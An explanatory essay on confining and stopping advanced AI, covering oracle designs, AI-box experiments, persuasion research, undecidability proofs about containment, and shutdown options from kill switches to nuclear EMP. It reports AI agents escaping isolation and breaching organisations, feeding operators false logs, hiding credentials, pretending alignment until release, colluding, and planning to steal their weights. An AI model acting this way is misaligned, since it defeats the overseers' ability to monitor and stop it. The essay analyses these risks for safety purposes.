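Proponents argue that an oracle should be easier to make safe than an AI that acts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an acting AI different values, but would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. An oracle's designers could therefore avoid most of the difficulty of specifying human values.

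Even a simple rule telling an AI to stay in its box is hard to define, because its designers have to specify what counts as the AI. The definition would have to cover the hardware, any exact or slightly altered copy of the code, and any set of programs that together behave in the same way. Requiring accurate answers isn't enough either, because most questions have many accurate answers and an oracle could choose between them for their effects. For example, a patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation may decide differently from one who hears that 10% die.

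Making a box safer also makes it less useful. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes one of the tightest boxes proposed. The AI looks for proofs of theorems that people have chosen, and a simple program checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid, so people never see the proof itself. Software can already do the checking, but it is harder to say how a list of true theorems would protect anyone from the next superintelligence. The page advises anyone who proposes such a box to explain how they would use it, because the concrete uses people think of are often unsafe or not very useful.

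### How much one bit can do

One way to make an oracle safer is to limit how much information its answers can contain. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a 5,000-word report of about 30,000 characters takes up 240,000 bits in an ordinary text file. The report could contain a persuasive argument or a blueprint with a hidden flaw, neither of which would fit in a yes-or-no answer.

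Short answers add up, however. Thirty yes-or-no answers can form about a billion different sequences. An oracle that answered ten such questions a day would produce 3,650 bits in a year, enough for a paragraph of about 75 words. Resetting the system therefore matters, because a version that remembers nothing will find it harder to spread a message over many answers.

Counting bits also leaves out what people do with them. Suppose a health ministry has two vaccines and promises to give 100 million people whichever one the oracle chooses. If one has a defect that only the oracle can detect, a single bit decides whether all those people get the defective vaccine. A 240,000-bit essay on the history of chess that nobody acts on would have far less effect.

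A better measure of influence is the gap between the best and worst outcomes that the AI can bring about by choosing among its permitted answers. Restricting the AI to yes or no limits it to two outcomes and stops it from proposing a course that nobody has examined, but doesn't bring those two outcomes closer together. People ask an oracle for advice because they expect the answer to matter, so when its answers are useful, the gap will often be wide.

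In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to solve this by changing what the oracle is rewarded for. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release.

Their first design is a counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the operators switch it off with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let F be the quantity people want to know, such as a share price in three months, and o the oracle's answer. Its reward is

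R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if nobody sees the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F, for example −(F − o)². The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to state what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer.

This suits warnings, because an oracle's flood prediction would describe what would happen if nobody received it, which is what people need to know before they build a wall. It is less helpful when the answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 made-up companies. When the predictions were public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network predicted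 6, it made 7.8. With training, the network's errors on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its errors on public ones did not.

The experiment illustrates the logic of the reward but does not test whether a superintelligence would respect it. The design needs an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate and an oracle that cares only about its reward. It also limits what people can ask. To find out whether a medical treatment works, they must be ready to test the treatment when the answer is hidden. In that case, they must also not put the same question to another oracle, because the first might anticipate this and take the second oracle's answer into account.

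The other design, a low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how counting bits can mislead. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a safe list of 32 messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and two colluding oracles could produce a dangerous one. The remedy is to check and reward the first half before running the second oracle, which is possible only if people can tell whether half an answer is right.

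They also warn against asking questions whose answers could make themselves true. If investors follow the oracle, its prediction that a company's share price will rise may be enough to make it rise.

### The person at the keyboard

Each of these designs has people outside the box, some of whom can open it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks a superintelligence could talk its way out, tested the idea twice in 2002 by playing the AI. Each time, he and a volunteer gatekeeper talked for at least two hours in a private text chat, and he agreed to pay the gatekeeper if they still refused to release him at the end. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July.

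After the second test he wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to it. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is" and both must treat the cure as real. Neither may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

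According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five attempts. Others have since played the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of giving in. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter there says the gatekeeper basically has to be bored for two hours and give the same refusal to every offer.

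These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. But he chose people who supported boxing and said they could not imagine giving in. The secrecy rule also prevents anyone else from judging whether his arguments would work on a trained guard. One reader, Hal Finney, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firm the refusal had been.

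The game's rules also make release easier than it would be in reality in some ways and harder in others. A real gatekeeper could take time over a decision and ask colleagues, and a careful laboratory would not give one person sole power to release the system. But a real AI could trick people into releasing it without their knowledge, its promises might be genuine, and it would be much more capable than Yudkowsky. In the games, some people who were sure they would refuse gave in to another human, so a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will refuse.

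Confinement can also fail without the AI persuading anyone to release it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle that becomes so important to the economy that people don't dare turn it off, whatever it does.

### Persuasion under test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion than was previously available. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

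In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a follow-up, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

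| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment, so the last row isn't quite comparable to the others. No individual in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

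The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A simple limit on output made the AI much less persuasive, which is encouraging for informational boxing. But the limited AI was still about as persuasive as expert debaters, who did change people's minds. A superintelligence might also be more persuasive per word than those debaters, though judging by this result, today's systems are not.

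A worse finding for gatekeepers is that people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

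That result doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because the study asked even less of people than the £20 test that the two had objected to. A gatekeeper who released a superintelligence would be acting far more against their own interest, despite training and explicit orders to refuse. The people in the study had no such orders, and most had no strong reason to resist.

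When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter in an election campaign, but it would do little to keep a superintelligence confined, because a gatekeeper who was persuaded only briefly could still release it.

A laboratory could require several people to agree before anyone released the AI. If three people each had a 10% chance of giving in, and those chances were independent, the chance of all three giving in would be one in a thousand. But they would be talking to the same AI, perhaps about the same plausible emergency, so their mistakes would probably not be independent. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but left the tests to others.

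### Holding the box for years

Even if a box holds today, people may learn little about whether the system inside is safe to release. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until someone released it. Suppose operators think there is a 30% chance that their system is misaligned, and give it a test that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate only to about 29%. Repeating the test helps only if a misaligned system sometimes fails it, and a system that is better at pretending would fail less often. The next section covers a formal proof that no program can decide in every case whether an AI is safe to run.

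Operators also have to know whether a system is still confined, and in 2026 they sometimes didn't. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had taken part.

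According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools.

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and their operators had not built anything like Bostrom's bunker. The harm was small, and people regained control each time. But two of the conditions for boxing failed in ordinary use, because operators set up the isolation incorrectly and were slow to discover that something had crossed it. Better engineering can reduce these mistakes, but it would have to do so at every company that builds such a system, for as long as the system runs.

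Some companies may not use a box. *Superintelligence 13* says that boxing, stunting and tripwires "seem to just stall a superintelligence", because somebody less careful can build an unrestricted one and overtake it. A political scientist in the comments complains that people who write about control keep saying "we", as if everyone building AI were on the same side. Rival states, and even rival agencies within one state, would be building it, and some would take fewer precautions than others.

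Defenders of confinement mostly accept that it would be temporary. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that imperfect precautions are still worth having. A good physical box leaves manipulation as the only way out, and operators can then add further checks. For example, they could ask several oracles with different designs the same question and prevent them from communicating. To lie undetected, an oracle would have to guess which lie the others would tell. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that its own verdict may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation. It mentions a scheme by Christiano for getting an unfriendly AI to solve certain kinds of problem safely.

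Whether a period of study is worth the risk depends on what people learn from it. The system in the earlier example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping each month. Suppose that releasing it today would carry a 20% chance of disaster. Keeping it confined for two years adds an escape risk of about 2.4%. If the operators learn enough in that time to halve the danger of release, the chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to about 88%. If they learn nothing, it falls to 78%.

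The calculation changes again if rivals are building their own systems. Suppose that in each of those two years there is a 5% chance that someone else's unconfined system takes over, and that a successful release today would prevent this. The chance of a good outcome after two years of productive study is then about 79%, slightly lower than if the system were released at once.

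## What the proof that containment is incomputable shows

Operators who had confined a superintelligence would eventually want to know whether it was safe to release. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no computer program could reliably determine this. They published a revised version under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021. In that version they suppose that people can confine the system perfectly, and ask whether anyone could then verify that it is harmless. Despite the title, the proof therefore doesn't address whether a superintelligence could escape.

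### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program will stop on that input.

Running a program can't show that it will never stop, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Predicting whether even one program will stop can be as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone could write a program that checks these numbers in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't. The program will stop if the conjecture is false and run forever if it is true, so predicting what it will do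 means settling the conjecture.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone claims to have one, called Halt. A programmer could write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that the program would stop, and stops at once if Halt predicts that it would run forever.

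When Contrary receives its own text as input, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can do what Halt was supposed to do.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as a function Harm(R, D), which returns true if running program R on input D will harm humans and false if it won't. For a superintelligence, R is its program and D is the state of the world. They prove that a correct version of Harm would also solve the halting problem:

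1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone. It then runs a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops on I, so it harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the result is true, T stops on I, and if it is false, T runs forever.
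5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. A correct Harm therefore cannot exist.

When T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm is dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could approve the program.

The containment problem adds a function Control(R, D), which must block R if it would harm humans and let it run if it wouldn't. Computing Control would require solving the harming problem, so it is impossible too. A function that blocked every program would stop every harmful one, and it fails the definition only because it would also block harmless programs.

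The result doesn't depend on a particular idea of harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that any property of what programs do is incomputable, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this includes superintelligence, so no general procedure can tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

### Every program and one program

It follows that no procedure can be right about every program and every input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers don't need such a procedure, because they only need to know about the particular program they intend to run. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

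Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and that its input may describe any program. The halting problem could then arise even for a single fixed system, because the programs it simulates would vary with its input.

But a system that can run any program need not run every program it receives. A laptop can run almost any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can still restrict it to approved software. The proof would apply to a particular AI if it would obey an instruction to run T on I and then harm people. An AI that reliably ignored such instructions would be harmless on all of those inputs, whether or not T stopped. CSER suggests that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and doubts that a system that ran them would deserve to be called superintelligent.

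Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape, to show how hard inspection is in practice. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols among those that have the same number of internal states, start on a blank tape and eventually stop. The best five-state machine known in 2021 stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could confirm that it was a busy beaver because about 40 others might still have stopped later. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved in 2024 that it was. People can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took 35 years from the machine's discovery, even with only five states.

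The claims became more modest between the two versions. The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract said this only of "total containment". The later version also includes the caveat that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, was less careful, quoting co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable".

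### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A checker can avoid the halting problem if it is allowed to refuse programs. Suppose it approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour, and otherwise refuses it. This checker always finishes. If its rules of proof are sound, it never approves a program that violates its definition of safety, but it refuses some safe programs.

Programmers already accept checks that reject some harmless programs. Compilers for many languages reject a program that tries to add a number to a piece of text, even if the faulty line would never run. Formal verification goes further and proves that a program does what its specification requires. Engineers have used it for train scheduling and to show that an operating system is correctly implemented.

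Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that a checker that is never wrong must refuse to certify some programs that people who trust it can prove are safe to certify. Consider a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker certifies that the program will stop, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops at once. A checker that is never wrong cannot certify this program, because certifying it would make the certificate false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be always accurate, trusted to be so, and at least as good as people at every such task.

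Losing this program would hardly matter, since all it does is contradict the checker. A checker that refused most useful programs would be a much bigger problem, but the theorem doesn't establish how many it would refuse.

People could also require the AI to supply the proof, an approach called proof-carrying code. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. In 2014, proof-checking software confirmed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, after human referees had been unable to check all of it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the AI could not take a safe action if the proof of its safety was too complex for the checker.

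### Building only systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. They want developers to start with a small set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They also want every system guaranteed to stop within a limited number of steps.

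A basic neural network already meets this condition, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so people could in principle run the network on all of them and judge every output. Melo and colleagues prefer to judge each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept.

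The guarantee disappears when developers put the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent, because the number of rounds is no longer fixed. A counter can restore the guarantee by forcing the system into a final state after a set number of rounds.

Every real computer has finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for it in principle. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This is little help in practice, because for a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the number of states has more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore want a much lower limit, such as 2^80. A machine checking a billion billion cases per second would get through 2^80 cases in two weeks.

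Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system safe. A program could print the design of a weapon and then stop. Their filter needs a judge that can recognise harmful outputs, and they say defining this judge is the main difficulty. A judge that examined outputs one at a time might also miss a plan spread over many.

They also suggest a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. But this would make a system stop only if it pursued that utility function, so the proposal depends on developers already being able to choose the system's aims. A counter outside the system's control doesn't depend on that.

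### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a certificate covers only the system that people checked. An AI that improves itself becomes a different program, which needs a new certificate. He proves that if a method of self-modification makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under certain technical conditions no procedure can tell for every program whether the next modification will keep it safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, so a general AI that keeps improving could not have one.

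This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always stops and never prints the number 10, and each modification adds 1 to whatever it prints. A program that prints 9 is safe, but its successor prints 10 and isn't, so the theorem applies. Yet if a program starts by printing 11, its output keeps changing with each modification, and we can still prove that it will never print 10.

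Gumbau Mezquita also shows that if a checker only tests a finite set of inputs, a program can pass every test and misbehave on other inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on tests, especially against a system that has information about them. But a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, one line of algebra shows that a program that doubles whole numbers never produces an odd number.

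His practical warnings are more convincing. Checking takes time, and a system that keeps running while people check its latest version is running uncertified. Operators could stop it after each modification, which would cause delays, or permit only a fixed set of modifications. He accepts that his theorem may not cover the second policy, but that policy would limit how much the system could improve.

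### What a proof would have to cover

Alfonseca and colleagues think restricting the kind of program can't work for superintelligence. People would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors and would take the whole state of the world as its input. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue more generally that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways.

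Neither argument rules out a provably safe superintelligence, since people can write provably safe programs in languages that can express any computation. But nobody has shown that such a system is possible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) notes that people can fully verify a tic-tac-toe program, but says he knew of no rigorous argument that controlling a superintelligence is possible even in principle. Today's AI would also be hard to prove safe, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

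The greater obstacle is defining harm. Engineers can specify that two trains must never have permission to enter the same stretch of track, but no comparable rule covers every way of harming people. Whether a chemical recipe does harm, for example, depends on who reads it and what they do next. Any proof would also rely on a model of the world, and a superintelligence might find where that model is wrong. CSER acknowledges that complex AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice, whatever is possible in principle.

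Yampolskiy argues that partial safety doesn't exist where the survival of humanity is concerned. However, as with the hazard rates discussed earlier, an error rate above zero need not make failure certain if it falls fast enough. If the risk that a dangerous system passes the check is 1% for the first version and halves with each one after that, the chance that no dangerous system ever passes is about 98%. Computability theory allows for such improvement but gives no reason to expect it, particularly if each new system is better than the last at finding the checker's mistakes.

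## Stopping a system that has escaped

A dangerous system could escape because its operators trusted a faulty check, or because they never confined it properly. Whether people could then stop it would depend largely on where it was running. If it was on a few racks in a data centre that investigators could find, they could try to disconnect those machines. If copies were running in dozens of countries, people would have to disrupt the internet or the electricity supply as a whole, both of which they depend on.

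### A system on known hardware

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines the easier case, in which US authorities try to stop an AI that has escaped its operators' control but is running on machines in the United States. Its definition of loss of control comes from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation. The definition excludes misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the system still has an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

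Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most damaging and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
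| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the firm that rents out the data-centre space | Many private firms have to act, any missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
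| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computers abroad |

The lowest rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents in tests may be able to get round monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about. The third rung is weak because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a stolen or licensed copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

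The white paper illustrates this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates so many new credentials that nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also collects payments disguised as consulting fees. The original developer can't switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the hardware. The firm running the agent notices nothing wrong, because the agent supplies it with false logs.

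The other five rungs are useful only if somebody notices the problem. If detection fails 30% of the time, the whole ladder fails at least that often, however good those five rungs are. If the six rungs were instead independent chances to stop the system, each failing 30% of the time, all six would fail in fewer than one case in a thousand.

The other failures aren't independent either. According to Colgan and colleagues, a power cut becomes relevant when the developer won't act, when it can't, when the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or when people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people responsible, so if they all happened at once, the AI might have caused them.

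### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government found tomorrow that an AI had escaped and only a power cut would stop it, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If private firms refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Current policy proposals don't solve this problem, because they mostly cover who should decide to stop a system and leave out how to carry out the decision.

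The legal problem matters most for a moderately dangerous system, like the agent in the invented case. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the law. But the physical problems would remain, and a superintelligence would probably make them worse.

One of those problems is backup power. Data centres have their own power supplies so that they can keep serving customers when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running, though two events can't show how every site would perform. Whoever ordered the electricity company to cut the power would therefore also need control of the site. If a site had enough diesel for two days and nobody entered the building, the system would keep running for two days after the cut, and for longer if fuel lorries could still get in.

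This matters because the authorities are in a race. A shutdown works only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere.

Suppose a court takes three days to issue an order to cut a system's power, and the backup power lasts two more. Even if somebody detects the system immediately, the order will stop it only if it needs more than five days to move. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

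Armed force could shorten the last step. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the cybersecurity expert Zack Korman imagines another company warning OpenAI about its agents, OpenAI replying that it can no longer stop them, and President Trump ordering a drone strike. Korman expects security failures to do harm short of extinction, leaving people time to learn and fight back. Shapira replies that he doesn't see anyone at the AI companies with an emergency off switch.

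Korman's argument is strongest for a system that is still in one place. A strike would work even if the site had backup power, and it would make a court order unnecessary, but it would destroy an expensive building and might kill the people inside. It would not stop copies elsewhere, and a government would have to be certain enough of the facts to bomb its own territory.

### The kill-switch debate of 2026

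By late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of powerful AI to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. DW explains that a company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes rather than use a physical switch.

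Ted Lieu also supports requiring companies to report incidents. Under the proposal described in *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from his office, companies would have seven days to notify a federal department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious cases. These deadlines would suit a government that wants to learn from incidents, but they would be too slow to stop one, since the July attack by agents on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

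The bill would strengthen the second and third rungs of the ladder, where developers act. That would help when a company's agents misbehave on its own servers, as most escaped agents so far did at first. It would not have helped in the white paper's hypothetical case, where the agent ran on hardware the developer didn't control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point in November. NDTV reports that she expects emergency overrides at different layers to help with some problems, but not with systems running on computers outside US jurisdiction or fully on their own.

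Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Trump was more confident, promising "a little gear" that would stop a robot he didn't like. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents need. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system, which includes an AI monitor, and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

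Automatic shutdown avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision, but it makes false alarms more harmful. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 100,000, there will be ten mistaken shutdowns a day, some perhaps in hospitals or banks. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real escapes.

Leaving the decision with people also carries a risk that they won't shut the system down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies find it hard to turn off their sources of revenue. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed. This criticism has been less fair to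 OpenAI since September 2026, when it paused most tool use by its most capable models after an incident. However, that pause mostly affected training and testing, and it would be harder to switch off a product with paying customers.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill outright, calling the scenarios behind it science fiction and arguing that the switch would cause the disaster. A mandatory shutdown channel would be a target, and a criminal or hostile state that gained access could turn off AI systems that many people depended on. This is a good reason to protect the channel and restrict what it can do, but without any switch, developers would have to improvise in an emergency.

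In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says a universal off-switch is technically difficult but essential. It would use a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or delete when it copied itself. He also proposes that manufacturers build permanent safety locks into chips, because nobody can prevent software from spreading. Chips already in use have no such lock, so the protection would grow only as owners replaced them.

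### Electromagnetic pulse

None of the six rungs would be enough against an AI that had spread worldwide. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice against such an AI. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent catastrophic threat and could function without human maintainers, an assumption that the next section examines. He selected three options that might have global reach: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI. He left out strikes on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

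A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer concentrates on the pulse's first and fastest part, because it does the most damage to electronics. At its peak the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components.

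Covering a large area with a strong pulse would take many explosions. To produce the peak field, a weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse may then reach more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, roughly the area of Iceland, receive more than three-quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150. Bigger bombs wouldn't help much, because the peak field barely rises with explosive power beyond a certain point. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and how far apart is unknown.

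Nobody knows how much damage even the peak field would do. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field inside to a tenth, so the one-centimetre conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete protect less, but still significantly. Large computing sites may be among the better-shielded buildings, although they would be the main targets. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer sees no practical way to resolve the uncertainty without setting off an actual pulse.

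Power lines are more vulnerable than computers because longer wires pick up more energy, so an attack might deprive an AI of electricity even if its hardware survived. It would do the same to people, who would need power and communications to deal with whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than it reduced humanity's ability to respond.

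Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because a wave of American warheads exploding over their territory would look like a first strike unless the United States had agreed on credible signals with them beforehand.

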